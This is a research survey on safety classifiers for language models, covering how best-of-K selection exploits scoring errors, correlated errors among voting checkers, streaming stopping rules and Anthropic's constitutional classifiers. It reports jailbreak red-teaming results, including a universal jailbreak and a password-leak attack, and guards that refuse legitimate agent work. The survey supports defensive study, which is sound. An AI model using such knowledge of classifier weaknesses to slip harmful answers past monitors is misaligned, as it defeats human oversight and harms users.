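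√K × ε,

and they prove that on some problems the loss really is that large, apart from logarithmic factors.

The square root comes from rare but large errors. A score that is off by 0.1 on one answer in 100 and exact on the rest has a root-mean-square error of only 0.01. But 100 draws have a 63% chance of including at least one misscored answer, and if its score is too high, best-of-K may well choose it. The loss is then about 0.1, which is √100 × 0.01.

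One remedy is a modified form of rejection sampling. The probability of accepting an answer is proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and a separate setting limits how much any answer's probability can grow, however many draws the system makes. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-K rose and then fell as K increased, while accuracy under the modified method levelled off.

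An ordinary threshold filter provides a similar protection because it multiplies every accepted answer's probability by the same factor, 1/Z. This protection is weakest when h is high, which is also when it matters most. In the earlier example, 1/Z is about 7 when h is 90%.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-K to an auction won by the bidder who most overestimated the prize. They prove that as the number of draws, K, grows, the true quality of the chosen answer either rises throughout, falls throughout, or reverses direction exactly once, from rising to falling or from falling to rising. The pattern depends on how true quality varies along the ranking, especially near the top.

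One experiment used 60,000 answers to one prompt and a scoring function that agreed with true quality except among its top-rated answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even when the disagreement covered only the top 5%, best-of-K did noticeably worse from about 50 draws onwards than a softer rule, which picks among the K answers at random with probabilities that rise with the score. The softer rule gained about 10% in true quality. Its strength needs tuning on a sample of answers whose true quality is known, which for a safety classifier means answers labelled by people or a better classifier.

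Neither team tested a safety classifier. The mathematics applies to any score, but the share of harmful answers among those a given classifier rates safest has to be measured, and it probably varies a lot between classifiers.

### Lessons from code and mathematics

Programming and mathematics provide the best measurements of what happens when a system resamples answers that fail an imperfect check, because researchers in those fields can find out which answers were wrong.

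In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs for tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the benchmarks' original tests as the filter and much more thorough tests to determine which programs were actually correct. Most models wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task.

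Resampling can't raise accuracy above the share of passing programs that are correct. For many of the weaker models, this limit was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so resampling could not have let them match it.

The team also asked when to stop drawing programs. They scored a correct program as 1 and an unanswered task as 0, and they subtracted a penalty for a wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, all four models in this comparison did best with at most five draws, even though drawing again carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, the models did best by not trying at all. The reason is the same as in the example of two flags in a row. Models solved the easy tasks within a few draws, so later draws went mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong.

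In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the same ceiling from an exact formula. The formula matches the one above for a capped number of draws, except that it uses correct answers instead of harmful ones. For a safety filter, the ceiling on the share of harmless answers is 1 − hm/Z, or 69% with the numbers used earlier.

Iyengar also used public data to measure how often wrong programs pass tests. On HumanEval, 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by this share was almost identical to the ranking by ability (correlation 0.97).

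This is consistent with the finding by Stroebl's team that weaker models did worse, because the two results concern different fractions. Iyengar's is the share of wrong answers that pass, which corresponds to m. The ceiling in the earlier study depends on the share of passing answers that are wrong, which corresponds to hm/Z. Suppose the weak model gets 90% of its programs wrong, the strong one gets 10% wrong, and every correct program passes. With Iyengar's two pass rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though each one is harder to catch.

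Unlike a fixed set of tests, a scoring function has a threshold that can be adjusted. Iyengar compared how often 19 reward models, which score answers for quality, passed wrong mathematical answers from Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When he reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is about what chance would produce.

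### What carries over to safety

The ceiling on redrawing follows from algebra, so it applies to any filter. Late draws also tend to go to the worst requests whatever the filter. Iyengar recommends remeasuring a check's error rates whenever the generator changes, including for safety decisions, and this seems right for safety classifiers. Without new measurements, a provider that uses last year's classifier and threshold with a new model doesn't know the value of m for that combination.

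The coding results don't show whether harmful answers from stronger generators will also get past safety classifiers more often. A strong programmer's wrong program passes most tests because it is usually almost right, but a strong model's harmful answer isn't almost harmless. It may be clearer and more explicit than a weak model's, and so easier to recognise, but a strong model is probably also better at disguising what it writes when asked.

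Withholding an answer also has different consequences in coding and safety. Iyengar counts an unanswered task as a failure, so filtering can lower the success rate when there is no second attempt. On a benchmark of software repairs, a filter lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 32.5% to 25.1% because it rejected good repairs. In safety, no answer is sometimes the best outcome, so a strict filter with no redraws can make sense. Also, no one in a coding benchmark tries to get wrong programs accepted, but an attacker can resubmit a request to a safety-filtered service and so create redraws that its operator never intended.

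Finally, coding researchers can settle disagreements by running more tests. No equivalent test exists for dual-use biology answers on which experts disagree, so any estimate of m for those answers depends on which experts judge them.

### Asking several checkers

Because a single checker can make mistakes, a service could use several. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2024) proposes having n copies of a language model vote on each answer. If at least k copies disapprove, the generator writes a new answer. The copies are identical but sample their reasoning at random, so their votes can differ.

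The test case paired a customer service bot that had a secret password with a prompt that often tricked it into revealing the password. Of 50 generated answers, 11 (22%) leaked something. Fifty checkers judged each answer, and they approved good answers 95% of the time and bad ones 18% of the time.

They made two forecasts from these figures. The simpler one assumes that all bad answers are equally likely to be approved. The failure rate then falls tenfold for each additional 3.5 times the compute of an unchecked answer, and reaches one in a trillion at 41 times that compute. The more cautious forecast gives each of the 50 answers its own approval rate, so bad answers that checkers approve more often count for more. The failure rate still falls exponentially, but reaching one in a trillion takes about 160 times the compute of an unchecked answer.

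They then ran the system with six checkers, rejecting an answer if four or more disapproved, until it had approved 1,000 answers. Of these, 32 (3.2%) leaked the password. The simple forecast had been 2.2% and the cautious one 4.2%.

The cautious forecast appeared to succeed only because the generator wrote fewer bad answers than the forecasts assumed. The system rejected 136 bad answers and one good one, and it missed 32 bad answers. The generator had therefore written 168 bad answers out of 1,137, or 15% rather than the assumed 22%. The six checkers together missed 19% of the bad answers, compared with 18% for a single checker and the 8% expected if their errors were independent. At the original 22%, the same miss rate would have produced a failure rate of about 5%, above both forecasts.

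The vote still helped in that the six checkers wrongly rejected only one good answer. A stricter voting rule would have caught more leaks. But a forecast of one failure in a trillion holds only if there is no bad answer that nearly every checker would accept, and a test on 11 bad answers can't establish that.

Larger studies suggest that such answers are common. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. They estimated how strongly the models' underlying tendencies to err were correlated, with 0 meaning independence and 1 meaning identical judgement. The median correlation was 1.00 for repeated samples from one model, the arrangement that Watts and Sokol used, and taking the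 majority of three samples barely reduced errors.

Different models did better, with average correlations of about 0.6 between models from different families. That still leaves a floor. In Li and Hai's simplest model, an infinitely large majority vote has an error rate of

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where p is each member's accuracy, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, the error rate falls from 20% to about 14%, and adding members can't lower it further.

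Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted correlations into an equivalent number of independent voters. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes,

and no panel with the same average correlation could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, while independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On 5.1% of the items, all nine were wrong. These items included many on which people disagree, which may exaggerate the overlap, although Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

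Extra votes help on some tasks but not others. In Iyengar's data, eight language models judged answers to mathematics problems, and a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. Replacing a single call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such calls raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On difficult science questions, the same change cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Voting amplifies the majority verdict, so it helps if most judges reject a typical bad answer and hurts if most accept it. More exactly, Iyengar shows that voting lowers the ceiling on redrawing when it increases the acceptance of bad answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of good ones.

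There is less evidence from safety itself. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compares several models that judge whether a jailbreak succeeded, and reports only moderate correlations between their verdicts. This suggests that a panel might help, although the correlations are between verdicts, not errors. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) provides contrary evidence from medicine, where many of the high-risk errors of three-model panels were unanimous.

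Choosing checkers from different developers may reduce shared errors, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture, but also between models that are individually more accurate. Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family after adjusting for ability and task. A checker that works from different information may help more than another model reading the same text, which is one argument for combining a classifier with a probe of the generator's activations.

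The protection that multiple checkers provide also depends on the voting rule. Requiring unanimous approval gives strong protection if the checkers' errors are independent. Five checkers that each accept a quarter of bad answers would all accept the same one only 0.1% of the time. That figure rises toward 25% as the correlation between their errors approaches 1. In Li and Hai's tests, most of the improvement over simple majority voting came from choosing a threshold based on how harmful it is to accept a bad answer compared with rejecting a good one. Accounting for the correlations added a smaller gain.

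### Does checking the output add anything?

Many services check the request and then the answer. If both checks make the same mistakes, the second adds little. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested this directly, on a small scale, by comparing a filter that read only the prompt with the tiered filter, which also reviewed the answers to prompts with middling scores. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, generated the answers. Of the 970 prompts, 720 were labeled harmful and 250 were harmless but sounded dangerous.

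| Filter | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input only, original threshold | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Input and output, original thresholds | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Input only, retuned | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Input and output, retuned | 3.9% | 4.0% |

The two filters are hard to compare at their original settings because one is stricter on both harmful and harmless prompts. The last two rows show the results with refusals of harmless prompts fixed at 4.0%. At that rate, output review reduces the share of harmful prompts answered from 4.6% to 3.9%, a difference of about five prompts out of 720.

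Even that may be an accident of tuning, since the researchers chose these thresholds on the same prompts they used for the comparison. When they tuned on only 60% of the prompts, the best "tiered" filter was one that never reviewed an output. On the remaining prompts, both filters answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of harmless ones.

At the original settings, the output check blocked 13 answers. The researchers judged seven of them harmful and six fine, including one about how to choke an opponent in judo. But the tiered design did let through some harmless requests that the input filter alone had blocked, such as "What is suicide?"

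This is weak evidence against output checks in general. Jev saw the answer without the prompt, so it couldn't judge the answer in light of the prompt, as an exchange classifier does. The study also counts any answer to a harmful-labelled prompt as a failure, even if the answer is harmless. A researcher read 40 of the answers counted as failures from the unfiltered model and found that six were safe. One of the main reasons to check outputs is to let through safe answers to suspicious requests, which this measure penalises. The study does show that adding a second check can look like an improvement when most of the change comes from a different threshold.

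### When a score is a probability

To decide between redrawing an answer and refusing, a service needs to know how likely the answer is to be harmful, but a classifier's score may not match that probability. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the texts scored 0.8 are harmful.

Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 0.0875 for its classifier, LLaDA-Guard, and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a strong competitor. LLaDA-Guard also made fewer mistakes with a confidence above 90%. Yet the largest version of Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, with an average precision-recall score of 94.1 against 92.7. Good ranking is enough for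 choosing a threshold from labelled data, but reading a score as a probability also requires good calibration.

Most such classifiers read a text and predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard instead hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them under each label. It uses the difference between the two log-likelihoods as a score, then converts the score into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

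A classifier's scores are not accurate probabilities of harm on real traffic if it was calibrated on data with a different share of harmful texts. If half the texts in that data were harmful, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a text is harmful. If only 1% of real texts are harmful, the same score means odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%. A service can easily correct for this if it knows its own share of harmful texts, but that share differs between products and between requests.

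Calibration also matters for best-of-K. If a classifier were perfectly calibrated for the answers to each request, picking the lowest-scoring answer would not make its score misleading. An answer with a score of 0.01 would have a 1% chance of being harmful, however many answers it was chosen from. Over-optimisation happens because scores are wrong at the safe end, and an average over all scores can easily hide those errors. The bland harmful answers in the earlier example, 1% of the total, would add only about 0.01 to the expected calibration error, a fifth of the gap between LLaDA-Guard and Qwen3Guard. With 100 draws, best-of-K would still return one of them 63% of the time.

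## What happens when an answer is judged before it is finished?

Most chat services stream their answers, displaying the text while the generator is still writing it. At 40 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes 25 seconds to write, and few people would wait that long in front of an empty screen. To filter a streamed answer, a service can either delay the text until a classifier has checked it or let the classifier judge fragments.

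Many systems show an answer as it is being written but hold back the newest part until it has been checked. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds back about one sentence. The user reads sentences that have already passed while the classifier checks the latest one and the generator writes the next into a hidden buffer. The average answer in the paper's tests had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the generator for every check would have added 576 milliseconds. Checking in parallel added 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, because writing a chunk took longer than checking one.

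A short delay is a small problem. It is harder for the classifier to judge a text whose ending doesn't exist yet. The missing ending needn't matter for narrow rules. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a streaming filter for a small, declared set of text rules that behaves exactly like a filter reading the buffered text. But the streaming filter isn't designed to handle paraphrase or context, and whether a text is harmful usually depends on both.

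### One flag ends the answer

A streaming classifier produces a score pₜ after each token t. Under the simplest stopping rule, the service stops at

T = the first t for which pₜ ≥ threshold,

and releases nothing from that token on. An answer gets through whole only if its highest score stays below the threshold, however harmless the rest of it looks.

Suppose that each check has a probability r of flagging a harmless text by mistake and that the mistakes are independent. The chance that n checks stop a harmless answer is then

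1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Number of checks | Harmless answers stopped at r = 0.05% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 20 | 1.0% |
| 200 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 39% |

Successive checks aren't independent because they read almost the same text. If mistakes come in runs, so that 200 checks amount to 10 independent ones, the filter stops 0.5% of harmless answers. If all 200 checks always agree, it stops 0.05%. Whatever the correlation, the total can't exceed the number of checks times the false-positive rate of each check (n × r), which is 10% here. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) uses this bound for a monitor that runs ten alarms at once on a language model's internal statistics. The monitor's thresholds missed the target on new data because there were too few healthy examples to set them accurately.

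A developer can avoid the correlation problem by measuring errors per answer. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) record the highest score that each harmless stream reaches and use those scores to set the threshold. With 999 harmless streams and a 1% limit on false alarms, the threshold is the tenth-highest of those scores. The limit then holds on average for new streams of the same kind, no matter how the checks within a stream are correlated.

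It matters whether a developer quotes a flag rate per query or per check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% on live traffic for the successor to Anthropic's first streaming classifiers. This is the share of queries flagged, so it already includes every check made during an answer, and multiplying it by the number of tokens would be wrong.

Developers also make the stopping rule less sensitive to a single odd score. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, waits for two unsafe verdicts in a row. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) stop an answer after two consecutive scores of at least 0.70 or a single score of at least 0.975. They kept the single-score condition because a rule that needs a long run of high scores can't catch a harmful answer of one to three tokens, and benchmarks contain so few of these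 answers that missing them hardly affects the average scores.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) stopped an answer once the classifier had flagged k tokens in total. As they raised k from 1 towards 10, the share of stopped answers that were actually harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. Because the count never resets, longer harmless answers are more likely to be stopped. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of tokens at random and k is 5, it would stop about 0.02% of harmless 500-token answers but 56% of harmless 5,000-token ones.

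Another option is to check the output more closely when a classifier flags it. In the video experiments by Cao and colleagues, a fast classifier that stopped the stream at its first alarm interrupted 4.4% of harmless streams and let through an average of 6.6 harmful frames per harmful stream. When an alarm instead called a slower, more accurate model, the system interrupted only 0.4% of harmless streams and let through an average of 2.35 harmful frames. Both figures improved because a false alarm from the fast classifier now used some extra computation instead of stopping the video, so that classifier could use a much lower threshold.

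### From one answer to a whole job

An agent is a model that works through a job in many steps, such as reading files and running commands, and each step may send a new request through the filter. The same formula applies, with requests in place of checks. If errors were independent and the false alarm rate were 0.05% per request, 9.5% of harmless jobs with 200 requests would have at least one false alarm. At 0.38%, the rise in refusals reported for Anthropic's first version, 53% of those jobs would.

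The share of jobs interrupted also depends on how correlated the false alarms are. Suppose they all fall on 1% of jobs, perhaps those involving pathogens, and each request in those jobs has a 5% chance of a flag. The average rate per request is still 0.05%, but only about 1% of jobs are interrupted, and an interruption is almost certain for the people running those jobs.

False alarms can also cluster on steps that nearly every job contains. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) analyses the errors of AGrail, a GPT-4o-based guard, on agents that use a command line. False alarms far outnumbered missed harms, and the largest groups of false alarms involved reading logs, listing files and deleting specific files. A false-alarm rate averaged over all steps would understate how many ordinary coding jobs such a guard disrupts.

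For this reason, researchers who test agents often count false positives per job. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a safe run as a false positive if any step triggers an intervention. An open-ended session has no fixed number of steps, so a limit per job is hard to set in advance. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026), a statistics paper, proposes limiting the chance of at least one false alarm within a moving window of time.

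When a guard raises false alarms on safe tasks, an agent can complete fewer of them. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that perceive and act in an environment, an agent without a guard completed 61.9% of safe tasks. It completed 59.2% with a guard that raised false alarms on 2.7% of them, and 45.2% with one that raised false alarms on 26.8%.

*AgentGuard* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a guard on the coding agent Claude Code. Completion of the harmless parts of tasks fell from 49% to 42%, which could be due to chance, but the guarded agent refused legitimate work in 58 of 300 runs, while the unguarded agent never did. Overall success, which also required handling adversarial steps correctly, rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The guard was worth having on these tasks, but they contained many adversarial steps, and it would help less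 on a workload with few.

### Labels that describe the ending

Training data usually has one label per exchange, harmful or harmless, but a streaming classifier must make a prediction at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph about fertiliser, then one turns into instructions for a bomb and the other into gardening advice. If the developer copies each exchange's label onto all of its tokens, the shared paragraph gets both labels. Ordinary training then pushes the predicted probability of harm for that paragraph to 50%, even though nothing harmful has appeared.

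Cunningham and colleagues change the training in two ways for their probe, which reads the generator's activations. They first smooth the scores. Let zₜ be the raw score at token t, before conversion into a probability. Training uses the average over the latest 16 tokens,

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +10, the average is about −3.1, which corresponds to a 4% probability of harm. The +10 alone would correspond to near certainty. In use, the system replaces this 16-token window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because that requires storing only one number.

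Then they weight the training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. At each token, the penalty ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label y. The loss for an exchange is

L = Σ wₜ × ℓ(y, z̄ₜ), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

The weights add up to one, and the tokens the probe scores as most harmful get most of the weight. A very small τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring token, while a very large τ spreads it nearly equally across all tokens. The team used τ = 1.

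For example, if the smoothed scores for three tokens are −4, −4 and 3, the probe's estimated probability of harm is 2% for each of the first two tokens and 95% for the last.

| | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if the exchange is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.70 | 1.03 |
| Softmax weights | 0.06 | 3.04 |

With equal weights, the probe is penalized heavily for scoring low during the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. With softmax weights, it is penalized very little for that, but about three times as much as with equal weights for confidently flagging a harmless exchange. This suits a stopping rule under which one flag blocks everything that follows. The probes were tested on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, with each probe's threshold set so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Smoothing and softmax weighting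 each let fewer attacks through, and combining them worked best.

However, the weights come from the probe's own scores, which are nearly random early in training. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, points out that a token with an accidentally high score can then dominate. SingProbe therefore weights all tokens equally until their scores have spread out, then shifts weight towards the high-scoring ones.

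Better labels are another remedy. Lenin and colleagues mark the character at which each harmful answer turns harmful and train the classifier to label all the text before that point as safe. Their first attempt still failed badly, because 98% of the harmful answers in the training set were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well in training by judging only the question. When they tested it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. It could even flag a refusal because the question was suspicious.

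The researchers then trained the model further on 106,043 answers built around these failures. About half of the harmful answers began harmlessly. Averaging the original and retrained models produced a model with 38% fewer false positives across six benchmarks.

### Detecting harm or forecasting it

A developer also has to decide whether a classifier should detect harm in the text so far or forecast whether the finished answer will be harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". A detector may let this pass because nothing in it is usable yet, but a forecaster should give it a high score.

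StreamGuard is a classifier that forecasts how harmful an answer is likely to become, based on its opening. To make the training labels, its developers had four language models each write four continuations of an opening, scored all 16 with an existing safety classifier and averaged the scores. This method also addresses the problem of labelling unfinished answers, since an opening such as "The" gets a low score if most of its continuations are harmless.

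Forecasting will stop some harmless answers, and better training can't prevent this. If 60% of the continuations of an opening are harmful, a perfect forecaster with a threshold of 0.5 stops every answer that begins this way, including the 40% that would have ended harmlessly. A perfect detector makes no such mistakes, but it acts only once harmful text exists, so the service needs a buffer to keep that text from the user. *FreoStream* (2026) describes the same difficulty, noting that a suspicious opening may prove harmless once the answer continues, while harmful text may follow an innocent one.

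The StreamGuard experiments measured this trade-off. Here, "on time" means by the end of the first harmful sentence. The false alarms are on harmless answers from the XSTest-Response test set, which use much of the same vocabulary as harmful ones.

| Training label for each opening | Harmful answers stopped on time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the 16 scores | 82.5% | 4.1% |
| Average score | 92.6% | 4.5% |
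| Highest of the 16 scores | 95.1% | 6.8% |

The forecast also depends on which model writes the continuations. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of harmful answers on time with continuations from one Llama model alone, but 85.9% with those from one Qwen model. A forecaster trained on continuations from one set of models may misjudge other models whose answers more often become safe after a bad start.

### What the experiments measured

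A classifier trained on finished answers works poorly on unfinished ones. Li and colleagues found that one such classifier, with 7 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it read them whole, but 36.8% when it judged them piece by piece. To train a monitor that judges answers as they are written, they built a dataset called FineHarm from 29,000 prompts and answers. They had a language model identify the harmful sentences, then labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in those sentences as harmful. Their streaming content monitor, trained on these word labels as well as labels for whole answers, stopped 2.3% of harmless answers and 97% of harmful ones. On average, it caught a harmful answer after reading 18% of the tokens.

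A classifier may stop an answer early because it detects harm quickly, or because it isn't really reading the answer. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 answers and compared these positions with the points at which classifiers intervened. Both the streaming content monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to intervene before any unsafe text had appeared. The paper attributes this to overfitting to keywords. Classifiers that correctly predicted unsafe text would produce the same pattern, but Lenin's team found a classifier that judges the question instead of the answer, which makes the overfitting explanation plausible.

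NExT-Guard itself needs no labels for individual tokens. It takes a classifier built for finished answers and uses a sparse autoencoder to break the classifier's internal activity into separate features. It then picks the 32 or so features that best distinguish unsafe texts and monitors them as the answer appears. Its stopping points closely matched the human marks. Unsafe text was easy to locate in the 300 answers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the method handles harm that builds up gradually.

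StreamGuard's timing test used 813 harmful answers. The classifier stopped 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. But in 91% of the examples the first harmful sentence was the first sentence of the answer, and a classifier that flagged every answer immediately would have scored 100%. The result is credible because the false-alarm rate was 4.5%, which shows that the classifier wasn't flagging everything.

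Yu and colleagues trained a classifier, SentGuard, on 62,000 full and partial conversations. They cut the partial ones more often near the point where harm began. Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of safe ones at some point. It intervened after processing between 5% and 27% of a harmful answer, depending on the benchmark. Classifiers built for finished answers did much worse on the team's own test set, in which answers include the model's reasoning. Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of the safe answers in that set at some point.

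*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports how much harmful text a classifier withholds. The paper's classifier, ResponseGuard, was trained on 123,093 examples of text and images and rechecks the answer after each sentence. It interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers, at a median of 7% of the way through, and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers.

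| Classifier | Harmful answers caught | Timing | Safe answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming content monitor | 97% | 18% of the way in, on average | 2.3% |
| StreamGuard | 95% | 93% by the end of the first harmful sentence | 4.5% |
| SentGuard | 90.5% within two sentences | 5% to 27% of the way in | 7.4% |
| ResponseGuard | 95% | 7% of the way in, at the median | 28.5% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because each team used different test answers and thresholds. Na chose his threshold for early interception, and says a deployment could give up some of that early interception to get fewer false alarms. At his published threshold, if 1% of answers were harmful, about 97% of the interruptions would be mistakes. Ordinary traffic is easier to judge than benchmark answers, so the share of mistaken interruptions would probably be lower in real use, but none of these four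 experiments measured it.

### What a stopped answer leaves behind

When a classifier flags a finished answer, the service can discard it before the user sees it. With streaming, the user may already have read half the answer when the classifier flags it. *ADTGuard* (2026) includes a token-by-token record of an answer that suggests ways to ridicule someone in polite-sounding language. The classifier's score first passed 0.5 at token 105 of 236, by which point the user would have received four suggestions. Stopping there held back six more suggestions and a closing reassurance.

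If a classifier wrongly stops a harmless answer partway through, the user may miss important information. For example, suppose an answer about a medicine gives the usual dose first and the warning about liver disease last. If the classifier stops the answer between the two, the user gets the dose without the warning, which the generator might never have written on its own.

Truncation is also more likely to cut off long answers. If each token independently had a 0.05% chance of triggering a false alarm, only 8% of harmless 5,000-token answers would reach their end, and users would receive about 1,800 tokens on average. Under rejection sampling, a long answer that passes at least arrives complete.

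Lenin and colleagues note that an application can also replace the rest of the answer with a safe ending, or let the answer finish and send it for review. Redrawing only the rest of the answer does not have the same effect as rejection sampling. In the earlier example of masking, rejection sampling cut the share of answers beginning with *a* from 50% to 2%. If the user has already seen the *a*, the service can redraw only what comes after it, so the share stays at 50%.

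Some services display text immediately, check the answer once it is finished, and withdraw it if the classifier flags it. This avoids judging incomplete answers, but the user may have read or copied the text before it disappears. Cao and colleagues therefore measure a filter by exposure, the amount of harmful material released before it acts. A filter that flagged every harmful answer just after the last word would detect all of them but prevent no exposure.

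Stopping an agent can leave a task unfinished as well as its text. If a classifier stops an agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database, half of the records will be in the old database and half in the new one. A chatbot user can ask again in a few seconds, but here someone has to work out which steps ran before anyone can safely restart the job. A retry may also fail at the same point, since an exchange classifier will probably process the same files and commands that triggered it the first time.

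## How do production systems combine models and classifiers?

Running an expensive classifier on every answer would cost a large AI service a lot of money, and blocking many harmless answers would drive users away. Developers therefore combine cheap checks that run on everything, more expensive checks that run only on suspicious cases, and a rule for merging the scores. Anthropic's measurements of several versions of its system show how much each part costs and what it adds.

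### Anthropic's first version

Sharma and colleagues started with a constitution, their term for a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and answers for every category on the list. The researchers then translated and paraphrased this text and added known jailbreak styles. They trained the classifiers on the result, together with harmless text collected from contractors.

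The permitted half of the list limits how much harmless text the classifiers flag. A developer can change what the classifiers flag by editing the list and retraining them, as Anthropic did in 2026 to make Fable 5's biology classifier flag fewer benign requests.

The team's prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard the same model, and 183 active testers spent at least 3,000 hours, by the team's estimate, looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of harmful requests. None of them got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype was so strict that it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, so the testers' failure is weak evidence of what a usable filter can withstand.

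For the improved version, the team built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and greatly lengthened the list of permitted content. They tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate on longer WildChat conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points.

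This version cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Its checks added 23.7% to the computation used to write answers. The team also tried instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier, in three ways. All three let more jailbreaks through, refused more ordinary conversations and used more computation.

A low average success rate doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Sharma and colleagues put a model guarded by classifiers online and invited the public to jailbreak it. The system held for five days. Over the last two days, four participants got the model to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants who solved at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours. They had an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would lack. Anthropic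 also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, which it wouldn't do in a real deployment.

The prototype also provides some evidence on whether output checks are worth having. On a sample of the testers' own prompts, Claude with only its trained refusals gave harmful answers about 14% of the time. An input classifier lowered this to 2%, and adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. That is a much larger gain than in the Jev experiment, but the prototype comparison didn't hold refusals constant.

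### Reading the request and the answer together

The first version used separate classifiers for the request and the answer, so neither could use the other's input. Cunningham and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. This classifier checks the request before the generator starts, then checks the request and the partial answer together every few tokens. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well when given the answer too.

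To compare the designs, the team paid testers to attack each one and counted high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the rebuilt older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate.

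The exchange classifier used 50% more computation for checking than the older design because it ran a Haiku-sized model on everything. The older design used a small model to read outputs, which make up much of the work.

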